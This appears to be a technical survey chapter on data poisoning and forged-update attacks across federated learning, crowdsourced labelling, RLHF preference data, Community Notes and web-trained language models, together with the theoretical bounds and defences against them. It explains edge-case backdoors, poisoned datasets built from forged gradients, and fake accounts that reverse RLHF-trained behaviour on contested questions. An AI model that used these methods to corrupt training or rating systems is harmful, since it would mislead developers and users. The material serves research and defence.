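
### Turning a forged gradient into a dataset

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one kind of system forgers have no advantage. The system is personalised: each user i has a model θᵢ of their own, and the server keeps a common model ρ. Training minimises

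$$\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert \rho - \theta_i\rVert^2 ,$$

where the first sum is the loss on users' own data and the second is a penalty for straying from the common model. A user with little data ends up near ρ, and a user with plenty mostly follows their own data. The server receives only the gradient of each user's penalty, 2λ(ρ − θᵢ), and moves ρ against the sum of these gradients.

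According to the theorem, if an attacker can use forged gradients to bring ρ to a chosen target, then they can use a false dataset to bring it as close to that target as they like, with the software running correctly. The converse also holds.

The proof has two steps. First, the forged gradients converge, and some local model would produce their limit, at least approximately. An attacker who keeps their local model fixed at this one exerts the same final pull on ρ, and because the losses are convex, training gives practically the same result. Second, the attacker makes up inputs and labels them as this local model would. With enough such data, ordinary training learns the model, which then exerts the same pull on ρ.

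For example, suppose ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, while one attacker wants ρ = 1. Under the squared penalty, ρ is the average of the 11 local models, so the attacker needs a local model of 11. In a linear regression, data on the line y = 11x will produce it. The data limited the gradient directly in the tennis example, but here they determine a local model, which can lie at any distance from ρ, and the penalty's gradient grows with that distance.

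The proof relies on these conditions:

- Every user's loss is convex.
- The server uses a constant step length.
- The forged gradients converge, so an attack that keeps changing direction is not covered.
- A user who supplies enough data gets the local model that those data describe, whatever the others supply. The paper calls this local PAC* learning and proves it for linear and logistic regression.

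The experiment used MNIST, with ten honest users who had 6,000 digits each and one attacker who wanted the common model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker first used forged gradients, estimating the honest users' total gradient from the last change in ρ and sending whatever gradient would move ρ to the target. This worked, and the attacker then converted the result into a dataset. Only 2,000 false data points were enough to counter the 60,000 honest ones. They were random images, chosen so that the attacker's model was highly uncertain about their labels, because such images give the most information about where the model's decision boundaries lie. Anyone could see that the images were not digits, but in federated learning the server has no access to the data.

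The forged attack failed when the penalty was the plain distance λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖ instead of its square. Each user then pulls ρ with strength at most λ, however far away their local model is. In the example with 11 users, the ten honest ones outweigh the attacker and ρ stays at 0, which is also the geometric median of the local models.

The theorem gives little indication of how much false data an attack needs. In linear regression, one point is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so a simple check would catch it. An attacker who uses inputs of ordinary size needs a number of points that grows with the square of the number of users, which is on the order of a trillion points for a million users. The theorem also doesn't apply to deep networks in general, because swapping two neurons leaves a network's behaviour unchanged,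 so data cannot single out one set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the argument only to the last layer of a network whose other layers are fixed, and only for attackers who can create an input with any internal representation they choose.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, object that the theorem covers only servers that add up gradients without a robust aggregation rule. The objection is fair for Krum or the trimmed mean, though the plain-distance penalty makes the sum somewhat robust.

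Farhadkhani and colleagues' impossibility result is more general because it covers any learning algorithm. It concerns the distance between the common model and the average of honest users' preferred models. With poisoned data alone, no algorithm can guarantee that this distance is less than f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two of those preferred models, even if honest users supply unlimited data. The constant f/(n − f) is the same for forged messages. The bound is due entirely to heterogeneity and is zero when honest users agree.

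### Training one common model

Most federated systems train a single model for everybody. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) asked whether defending such a system against forged updates is excessive if real attackers can only poison data. They proved that f users with entirely false datasets can force an excess loss of order δG²/μ, and that user-side momentum with a trimmed mean limits the excess loss from forged updates to the same order.

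The two kinds of attack also slow training to a similar degree. To get within ε of the floor under data poisoning, any method of this type needs a number of steps of order

$$\frac{1+f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\varepsilon} + \frac{L}{\mu}\log\frac{Q_0}{\varepsilon} ,$$

where Q₀ is the excess loss at the start and σ² is the total variance of single-example gradients within a user. Ten poisoners among 100 users therefore make the first term 11 times as large as it would be without them. The robust method achieves this rate against forgers, except that its first term is larger by a factor of L/μ.

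However, the study establishes only that the guarantee against forgers scales with the number of hostile users in the same way as the damage poisoners can force. For ten hostile users in 100, the guarantee allows an excess loss of about 3.8G²/μ, more than a hundred times the proven minimum for poisoners. A forger could therefore do far more harm than a poisoner without contradicting either bound.

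The same study compares hostile users with bad data scattered among honest ones. If b of every honest user's m data points are false, the unavoidable excess loss becomes of order

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu} + \frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} .$$

To reach this bound, each phone takes a trimmed mean over the gradients of its own examples, and the server then takes a trimmed mean over the phones. Heterogeneity affects only the first term. If a tenth of all data is false, it therefore does more harm concentrated in a tenth of the users than scattered across users when G² is larger than σ², and less when G² is smaller. Farhadkhani and colleagues expect the concentrated attack to be worse in practice because users differ so much. This is less clear for a language model, since the gradients of single sentences vary greatly even within one person's text.

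### How forgers can do more harm on new data

All these results concern how well training minimises a loss. Boudou and colleagues instead study generalisation, which is how well a model trained on fixed datasets performs on new data. They measure an algorithm's stability, which is the most that the loss on any single example can change when one data point of one honest user is replaced and the model is retrained. The expected gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data is at most this change.

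Their server uses a rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients that vary least. For convex losses, an attack adds instability of the following orders:

$$\frac{f}{n-f}\ \text{ with poisoned data,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}\ \text{ with forged updates.}$$

Both rates are multiplied by the number of steps, the step length and the square of the largest gradient norm that any example can have. The poisoning rate is exact up to constants. The forging rate is a lower bound, proved only when at least a third of the users are hostile. The table leaves out constants.

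| Hostile users out of 100 | Poisoned data | Forged updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | At most 0.33, no matching lower bound |
| 34 | 0.52 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 |

Without hostile users, the corresponding figure is 1/(nm), or 0.0001 for 100 users with 100 data points each. Even the weaker attack therefore makes training much less stable in the worst case.

Forgers have an advantage over poisoners because they can send values outside the range of real gradients and react to what they see during training. In one example, five of 15 users are hostile, and every real gradient lies between −1 and +1. Five honest users send +1 and five send −1. The hostile users send +2, which no data could produce. The rule averages the ten values that vary least, which are now the five at +2 and the five at +1, so it returns 1.5 and ignores the honest users at −1. If a single honest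 data point changes, the hostile users notice the slightly different gradient and switch to sending a million. The rule then discards their values and averages the honest ones, which gives about 0, so changing one data point has changed every step of training by about 1.5.

A poisoner has to choose a dataset before training starts, and its gradients stay within the normal range. Instability then comes from changes in which gradients the rule keeps. Suppose three users, one of them hostile, send 0, −1 and 0.999. The rule averages the two closest values, 0 and 0.999, and returns about 0.5. If changing one of the first user's 100 data points moves that user's gradient from 0 to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the result jumps to about −0.5. But a rule that averages n − f gradients can swap at most f of them in this way, and each has limited length, which gives the rate f/(n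 − f).

Neither rate contains G, but heterogeneity still matters. The forging example needs honest users split into two opposed groups. The proof of the upper bound starts from the spread of honest gradients, then replaces it with its largest possible value. If honest gradients nearly coincided, forgers could add little instability. That spread includes sampling noise as well as heterogeneity. The two can't be told apart in the theorem that turns the stability gap into a gap in generalisation error, because it assumes one data point per user.

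According to that theorem, when a third of the users are hostile, forging in some cases causes at least on the order of twice as much generalisation error as any poisoning attack. The factor grows as the hostile share approaches one half. In a simulation of the worst case with 15 users, forged updates did more harm than poisoned data at every number of hostile users from one to seven. It is unknown whether the rates themselves differ when less than a third of the users are hostile.

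This does not contradict the 2024 study, which examines how accurately the server estimates the direction of descent when users draw fresh data at every step. Boudou and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs that an update comes from data fixed in advance. Such proofs would stop attackers from forging updates, but attackers could still poison the data.

### Evidence at the scale of deployed systems

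Experiments on robust rules typically assume that 10% to 25% of users are hostile. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that such fractions are absurd for a real system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. They considered at most 0.1% realistic for poisoned data and 0.01% for forged updates. The limit for forged updates is lower because the attacker must break into each device and keep the malicious code working as the app changes.

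They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 users, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. The table shows the percentage accuracy they report for plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% forge updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

On these figures, forgers did more harm than ten times as many poisoners. The results for FEMNIST are uncertain, though, because another part of the same paper reports losses of about two points for forging and five for poisoning. When the server used a robust rule, or simply limited the length of every update, most attacks caused losses of less than one point, even when 1% of the users were hostile. Limiting how much data each user could contribute also made poisoning nearly harmless. The 2022 equivalence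 theorem assumes that an attacker can supply as much data as the attack requires, which this limit prevents.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the small share of users that takes part in each round. With 50 participants and 0.01% of users hostile, only one round in 200 includes a hostile user. But real rounds can be much larger, and with 500 phones, one round in 20 includes a hostile user. With the 6,500 phones of Gboard's later models, almost every second round does. The accuracy figures are also the highest reached in any round, so a model keeps its earlier score even if a forged update later ruins it. The evidence that plain averaging needs no defence is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a simple limit on update length works.

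Later work on poisoned data reached a similar conclusion. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found a negligible loss of accuracy under plain averaging when up to 5% of users poisoned their data. Even with 40%, the loss was minor if each falsified only about a quarter of their examples. The simulated users differed in how much data they had, a mild form of heterogeneity.

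Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator keeps out fake accounts. In the main rebuttal, *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) point out that an attacker doesn't need to break into real phones, because a laptop can imitate many phones with emulator software. They also explain why earlier forged-update attacks looked weak. In a test on MNIST with a trimmed mean, those attacks eventually reversed the direction of more than a third of the parameter changes from one round to the next, so much of the damage cancelled out. Their own attack picks a random direction at the start and pushes that way in every round, pushing less hard whenever the defence seems to be filtering it out. It needs no knowledge of honest users' data or of the defence. They report that it broke eight defences on five datasets, in many cases reducing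 the model to random guessing.

The MNIST test had one fake user for every five genuine ones, which would mean 200 million fake phones in a system of Gboard's size. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 users, with 1% taking part in each round, and found that its forged updates did more damage as the share of hostile users grew from 1% to 30%. Even 1% is a hundred times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for forgery. The two sides disagree mostly about how many users an attacker can control, which depends on how well an operator can detect fake accounts. None of these attacks was tested on a live system.

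The lower bounds also predict small losses when few users are hostile. For a statistic such as the share of "Federer" completions, the bound is 5.6 percentage points when a tenth of the users are hostile and 0.05 points when a thousandth are.

### Rare inputs

That prediction changes for subjects on which few honest users have data. In the dialect example, ten hostile users could defeat every method because only ten of the 90 honest users wrote the dialect. If only 0.1% of honest users have data on some subject and the others' gradients are zero there, then B² = 999 and the breakdown point is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues call 0.1% a realistic fraction of poisoners, but they studied only attacks on overall accuracy, and errors on such a rare subject would barely change overall accuracy.

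Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tested attacks of this kind, called edge-case backdoors. The attacker picks inputs that are unlikely to appear in other users' data and gives them a false label. For example, an image classifier learns to label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks, and a model that suggests the next word learns to complete sentences about Athens negatively. The hostile users mix the mislabelled inputs with ordinary, correctly labelled data so that the model stays accurate on everything else.

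Earlier backdoors planted through data alone failed because the server averaged the attacker's update with many honest ones. But when a backdoor targets edge cases, the honest updates contain little that would correct the false label. Wang and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded on image, handwriting and text tasks when 0.5% to 1% of users were hostile, and that poisoned data alone could be enough. These fractions are five to ten times the 0.1% limit proposed for poisoners. Attackers who could also control the training on their devices kept their updates close to the current model, which helped them get past both Krum and limits on update length. When the attack was carefully tuned, Krum even strengthened it.

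Attacks on common inputs are harder because many honest users hold correctly labelled examples of them. In *Partner in Crime*, Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024) study attacks that make a model mistake one whole class for another, and acknowledge that established defences greatly reduce the effect of these attacks. Their method for strengthening such attacks raised the success rate of poisoned data by a median of 15% to 37%, relative to the unassisted attack.

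It is still an open question whether attackers who forge updates have a provable advantage over those who poison data when they target particular inputs. The 2024 study by Farhadkhani and colleagues leaves this to future work. For rare inputs, poisoning can be enough for an attack to succeed. Stricter filtering has a drawback, because Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out the attackers also removed honest users with unusual data. Those may be the only users whose examples could correct the false label.

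## Crowd-sourced labels, ratings and preferences

An operator who pays people to label photographs can show the same photograph to several of them and see who tends to agree with whom. This is often enough to estimate how reliable each person is, even without knowing any of the correct answers. A federated server cannot give several users the same example, because each phone trains on its owner's own text.

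The standard model for doing so comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes its assumptions. Every item has one true answer. Each worker has a confusion matrix, a table of fixed probabilities that the worker will give each possible answer when a particular answer is true. Given the true answer, workers make errors independently of each other. In a simpler version, the one-coin model, each worker has a single accuracy for all items.

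### How agreement reveals reliability

Suppose there are two possible answers and worker i is right with probability $p_i$. Define the worker's skill as $s_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) = p_ip_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1+s_is_j}{2} .$$

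The operator can count how often each pair of workers agrees and use that to compute the product of their two skills. Three workers give three products, which are enough to find all three skills. For example, suppose Ann and Ben agree on 90.5% of items, and each of them agrees with Carl on 59%. The products are 0.81 for Ann and Ben and 0.18 for the other two pairs. Ann's squared skill is then 0.81 · 0.18/0.18 = 0.81, so her skill is 0.9 and her accuracy is 95%. Ben's accuracy is also 95%, and Carl's is 60%.

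The agreement rates would be the same if all three skills had the opposite sign, with Ann and Ben wrong 95% of the time. To rule this out, the operator has to assume that workers do better than guessing on average.

Once the operator knows each worker's accuracy $p$, the best way to combine answers in the one-coin model is a weighted vote. If there are two possible answers, a worker's weight is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Ann's weight is 2.94 and Carl's is 0.41, so Ann outvotes seven people like Carl.

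### When honest workers hold different opinions

Ten honest workers who are each 95% accurate are hard to outvote on a factual question. If three fake accounts always give the wrong answer, the right answer still wins as long as at least seven of the honest workers give it, which happens 99.9% of the time. With 1,000 such workers, an attacker would need about 900 fake accounts to outvote them.

Suppose the ten honest raters are asked which of two replies is better, and they split six to four. Three fake accounts that side with the four win the vote by seven to six. Recruiting more honest raters from the same population does not help much. If 600 prefer one reply and 400 the other, 201 fake accounts, about a sixth of all the accounts voting, are enough to reverse the result.

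Estimating raters' reliability makes this worse. Suppose the raters compare many pairs of replies, and six of them always prefer the shorter reply while four always prefer the longer one. The one-coin model fits these data perfectly, with a skill of +1 for the six and −1 for the four. It therefore gives four honest people an accuracy of 0%, and a weighted vote would count their choices as evidence for the opposite answer. If the three fake accounts join the four, that camp becomes the larger one, and the same model gives the fake accounts an accuracy of 100% and the six honest raters 0%.

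Milder disagreement has a similar effect. If the two camps agree on half of the questions, raters from different camps agree as often as they would if one of them were guessing. A least-squares fit to the ten honest raters' agreement rates gives the six in the larger camp a skill of 1 and the four in the smaller camp a skill of 0.

In both cases, the model goes wrong because it assumes that each item has one true answer. If the majority's taste counts as the truth, the minority's "errors" all fall on the same questions, which also violates the assumption that errors are independent. The model therefore cannot distinguish people who share an opinion from people who collude. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective truth does not always exist, for example in medical diagnosis, judging the sentiment of a text or evaluating art.

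### Methods that allow for hostile workers

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, let almost half of the workers do anything they like, including collude perfectly. They extend the formula for agreement to workers whose chance of error varies from item to item:

$$\Pr(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) = \frac{1+s_is_j}{2} + 2c_{ij} ,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the covariance of the two workers' error probabilities across items. It is positive if the two tend to go wrong on the same items. A worker who follows the one-coin model has the same error probability on every item, so their covariance with everybody is zero. The method looks for skills and covariances that fit the observed agreement and leave at least n/2 + 2 workers with zero covariance and an error rate below one half. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that at most one solution exists. With 100 workers,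 52 must follow the model and 48 can be hostile.

They also show why it is not enough for half of the workers to be reliable. In their example, the same agreement rates fit two solutions, one in which only the first half of the workers are reliable and one in which only the second half are. The general lower bounds rest on a similar two-case argument.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data. If β is the largest error in the observed agreement rates, the error in the estimated error rates is at most of order β^(1/4). Since β shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items a pair has in common, halving the bound takes 256 times as many items.

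In practice, many pairs of workers have no items in common. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) addresses this case. In the one-coin model, the products $s_is_j$ form a matrix of rank one, so a single list of skills determines every entry. The operator knows only some of the entries, and a hostile worker can corrupt a whole row and column. The algorithm starts with a guess at everyone's skill. For each partner j who shares items with worker i, it then estimates $s_i$ by dividing the observed product by the current guess at $s_j$. It takes a trimmed mean of these estimates, dropping the F highest and F lowest and averaging the rest, and repeats the process with the updated skills. F is the largest number of hostile partners that any worker may have.

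Whether this works depends on who shares items with whom, because hostile workers do more harm if they overlap with many others. For sparse random assignments, the method tolerates a hostile fraction of about 1/(2 ln ln n), which falls to zero as n grows, but so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion workers. Ma and Olshevsky tested the method on 17 public datasets to which they added corrupted workers, and on 16 of them it beat all twelve competing methods, including plain majority vote. On five large datasets, it coped with about half of the workers being corrupt. Other methods did better on some of the original datasets, without the added corrupted workers. In the one dataset of the 17 where the method did not beat all the others, the ordinary workers did not appear to be reliable, but workers who simply disagreed with each other would look the same.

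*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses the full Dawid–Skene model, in which a worker may be good at recognising some classes and bad at others. With K classes, K² numbers describe an honest worker, so the agreement rates of all honest workers are combinations of at most K² patterns. The method sorts workers into two groups according to whether their agreement rates fit such a structure. To decide which group is honest, it then needs outside information, such as the assumption that most workers are honest or the identity of one trusted worker. With a trusted worker, the method can work even if most workers are hostile, as long as there are more than K² honest ones.

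In a simulation with 60 workers and three classes, the method identified hostile workers almost perfectly when they all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items. When the attackers imitated honest workers on most items and colluded on only a few, the method put everyone into one group and detected none of the attackers. Traganitis and Giannakis leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

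These methods all need a record of each worker's answers to many items. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider a single yes-or-no question. They compare each rule for combining answers with an ideal forecaster who knows the honest experts' answers and how these relate to the truth. When the loss is the absolute error, the trimmed mean has the smallest worst-case regret, provided the share of hostile experts is not too large. In the factual example, it drops three answers at each end, so ten votes against three become seven against none, and the forecast is 100%. In the example about opinions, seven against six become four against three, and the forecast is 57%, which at least shows how close the vote was. But the theorem assumes that all honest experts are equally accurate about one true state of the world, and Guo and Kong find that in broader settings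 a small group of adversaries can attack any such rule effectively.

None of the four methods allows honest disagreement about the answer itself, though they differ in what happens to an honest dissenter.

| Method | What honest workers must do | Treatment of honest dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | At least n/2 + 2 have a fixed error rate below one half | Use up places in the hostile allowance |
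| Ma and Olshevsky | Everyone who is not hostile has a fixed accuracy | Count as corrupted rows and columns |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | More than K² err independently, given the truth | Can end up in the group labelled hostile |
| Guo and Kong | All have the same accuracy | No place in the model |

If 30 of 100 workers are honest but share a minority taste, the first method can tolerate only 18 hostile workers instead of 48, and it then recovers the majority's taste. The choice of trusted worker may determine which group's taste the third method treats as the truth.

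An older approach separates a worker's skill from their intentions. Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, model a hostile worker as someone who can often find the right answer but deliberately gives another. Some of their methods identify skilled workers by their tendency to agree with each other, which allows a skilled minority to outweigh a crowd that answers at random. But colluding accounts also agree with each other, so these methods could mistake them for skilled workers. Kurve and colleagues can check workers against probe questions that experts have answered, but experts can't supply correct answers to questions of taste.

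### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers of language models collect judgements of taste on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} .$$

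The language model then learns to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard formula assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One refinement gives each rater a parameter for how closely their choices follow the common scores. This parameter corresponds to skill in the one-coin model and has the same weakness, because a rater with different tastes looks like a careless one.

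According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the usual method treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference function. If 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the fitted difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The fitted difference would be the same if every rater were undecided and chose A 60% of the time.

The next step of training magnifies a small majority. With a penalty of weight λ, the ideal trained model multiplies its initial odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\lambda}$. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model initially writes A and B equally often. After training on the six-to-four split, it writes A 98% of the time. If three fake accounts also choose B, the share of A falls to 18%. If instead A is the factually correct reply and the ten honest raters choose it 95% of the time, its share stays above 99.9% despite the three fake accounts.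 Attackers can therefore reverse the model's behaviour on a contested question even when there are too few of them to affect its answer to a factual one.

An attacker who can alter individual comparisons does not need fake accounts. Altering 10% of the comparisons can lower a reply's support from 95% to 85%, which leaves it the favourite. If only 55% of comparisons favour the reply to begin with, the same attack can lower its support to 45%, which makes the other reply the favourite.

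*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that a preference dataset typically contains the prompts, the replies, the choices and often the times. Without the raters' identities, no method based on agreement can run. Konstantinov and colleagues' result about merged sources suggests that losing the identities is serious even when all honest raters agree. The 2026 paper also suggests that a rater's choices may shift with their state, so the same person may not give the same answer twice.

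*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether every recorded choice expresses a preference. It describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers from people who have no preference. If this is right, some of the observed disagreement is neither error nor a difference in values, and an operator would need to know how much before deciding how to combine the rest.

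### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters have a genuine opinion but misreport it to gain influence, which places them between honest raters and attackers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want different things and may also lie about what they want.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count. Under this voting rule, a reply gets one point from each rater for every rival that the rater ranks below it. Suppose six raters rank three replies A, B, C, in that order, and four rank them B, A, C. Reply A wins with 16 points against 14 for B. Without using any fake accounts, the four can make B win by pretending to prefer C to A, which lowers A's score to 12.

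Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse raters whose rewards are weighted sums of a reply's features. In their simplest example, one rater cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Reply a has feature values (1/2, 1/2) and reply b has (3/4, 0). If both raters are truthful, a wins with a total reward of 1, against 3/4 for b. If the first rater also claims to dislike the second feature as much as the other rater likes it, the two weights for that feature cancel, b wins, and the first rater's own reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

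With more raters, the damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make a recent method designed for people with diverse preferences almost arbitrarily bad. The rater exaggerates a preference about a feature no one else cares about, so no honest answers counteract it. The hostile users in the dialect example exploited the same lack of honest answers.

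A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/n of the best possible average reward for n raters, however many comparisons each supplies. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can be very bad for most voters.

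They then propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. It fits a separate set of reward weights to each rater, takes the median of each weight across raters, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of the result. With d features and m comparisons per rater, a rater can gain at most on the order of √(d/m) by lying, times a factor for how well their comparisons cover the possible policies. The shortfall from the best average reward is of order

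$$\sqrt{\frac dn} + n\sqrt{\frac dm} ,$$

leaving out logarithms and another factor for coverage. The second term is demanding. With 100 raters and ten features, it falls to 0.1 only when each rater supplies ten million comparisons.

One assumption is that, for any combination of average feature values within fixed ranges, some policy can achieve it. For example, a language model would have to be able to become more cautious without becoming less helpful. The first term also relies on the median of the raters' weights approaching their mean as n grows, which fails in a lopsided population such as the one with 70 Federer fans for every 30 Nadal fans.

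A strategyproof method also does not stop an attacker with several accounts. The theorem limits what one rater can gain by changing their own answers, but fake accounts add raters. In the six-to-four example, three fake accounts still move the median from one camp to the other. Preventing this requires checking who is behind each account.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a large deployed system that models differences in viewpoint explicitly. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An open-source algorithm decides which notes to publish. Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe how it predicts the rating that rater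 u gives to note n (here n stands for a note and not for the number of users):

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_uf_n .$$

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the rater's friendliness. The number $f_u$ places the rater on a single axis of viewpoints, and $f_n$ places the note on the same axis. The note's helpfulness, $i_n$, is the part of the rating that these terms do not explain. The basic rule is to publish a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

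In the six-to-four split, suppose the six have viewpoint +1, the four have viewpoint −1, μ = 0.2, and everyone's friendliness is zero. If the six rate a note 1 and the four rate it 0, the formula fits exactly with $i_n$ = 0.3 and $f_n$ = 0.5, and the note stays unpublished. Adding three fake accounts that always side with the four changes nothing, because the exact fit depends on how each camp rates the note, not on the camp's size. A note that both camps rate 1 gets $i_n$ = 0.8 and $f_n$ = 0, and is published. The algorithm thus avoids treating the minority camp as unreliable, but it doesn't publish notes that divide the camps, even correct ones.

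The approach has limits even if everyone is honest. It allows for only one axis, so the other terms absorb any differences that do not line up with it. The parameters are also hard to estimate from few ratings. Truong and colleagues ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings, which they generated from the algorithm's own formula so that they knew each note's true helpfulness. When there were no opposed camps and 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 92 ratings per note, distributed as on X. In this larger simulation, the algorithm left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition they tried. Sparse ratings are probably not the only cause, because the notes in the larger simulation also varied more in helpfulness.

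Some honest differences did more harm than others. When raters varied widely in friendliness, more than 80% of helpful notes stayed unpublished, even though the formula has a term for friendliness. When the notes were strongly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful. Polarised raters, however, reduced the share of published notes that were unhelpful. The algorithm also did better when raters mostly rated notes from the opposite side.

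Truong and colleagues then added hostile raters who marked down any note they considered good enough to publish. These raters did not coordinate, and there were no opposed camps. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. A filter normally removes raters whose ratings often conflict with the final decisions. It worked well when there were fewer hostile raters, but beyond 12% they shifted the consensus by which the filter judges everyone. Reliability scores have the same weakness, but here it appeared at a hostile fraction far below one half. Truong and colleagues also report that 5% to 20% of raters acting strategically can suppress notes of their choice.

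These results come from simulations and do not show that anyone has done this on X. The test of uncoordinated attackers used a single run for each combination of settings. Still, the number of accounts required is not out of reach. In the simulation, 12% of raters is about 1,300 accounts. TikTok reported just over 80,000 contributors in July 2025, and 12% of them would be fewer than 10,000. By comparison, a tenth of Gboard's users would be 100 million phones.

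Most notes submitted on the real platform are never published. Truong and colleagues cite figures from other studies showing that X published 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. The published share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. Meta publishes about 6%. One study found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never showed it to users. The low publication rates do not prove that the algorithm suppresses good notes, since many submissions may be poor or attract too few ratings. The 74% figure is stronger evidence because it counts only accurate notes, but a lack of ratings or manipulation could also have kept those notes from being shown.

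Authors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue contributing. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. If honest raters leave in the same way and hostile ones stay, the hostile fraction rises even if no new attackers join. If 400 honest raters left a group of 1,000 that included 80 hostile ones, the hostile fraction would rise from 8% to 13%, just past the point at which the simulated system failed.

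## Large models trained on web text: how far the impossibility argument reaches

The operators of Community Notes know which account gave each rating. By contrast, a large language model learns mostly from text by people who never signed up to contribute, and its developer often knows little more about the source than the page's address. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022, revised in 2023) that such a model cannot be both highly accurate and secure. Their paper covers both privacy and poisoning, and its argument about poisoning relies on the minimum error that is unavoidable when users differ.

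### The argument

Large models need a great deal of text to be accurate, and most text comes from ordinary people. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the English Wikipedia contains 4 billion words and all books together about 10 trillion. In a decade, a billion people who each type 300 words a day produce a hundred times as many words as all those books contain. The training text of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, was half social media conversations and 4% Wikipedia. A developer who used only vetted sources would get a less accurate model.

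Accurate models also have to be large. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence that models perform best when they fit their training data completely, including rare examples, which takes an enormous number of parameters. The people who write the data differ from one another. Their writing style often identifies them even in an unsigned message, and they complete phrases such as "vaccines are" in contradictory ways, no matter how much text each person supplies.

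The last step is to show that a method that trains securely on every possible loss must also estimate means securely. No method can reduce the error in that estimate below the error floor, which grows with the differences between honest users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can be secure if most users are honest, share one distribution and supply enough data. They consider this assumption dangerous for large models and warn that positive results based on it "can be very misleading". They are right about the guarantees, since the error levels off instead of vanishing when users differ.

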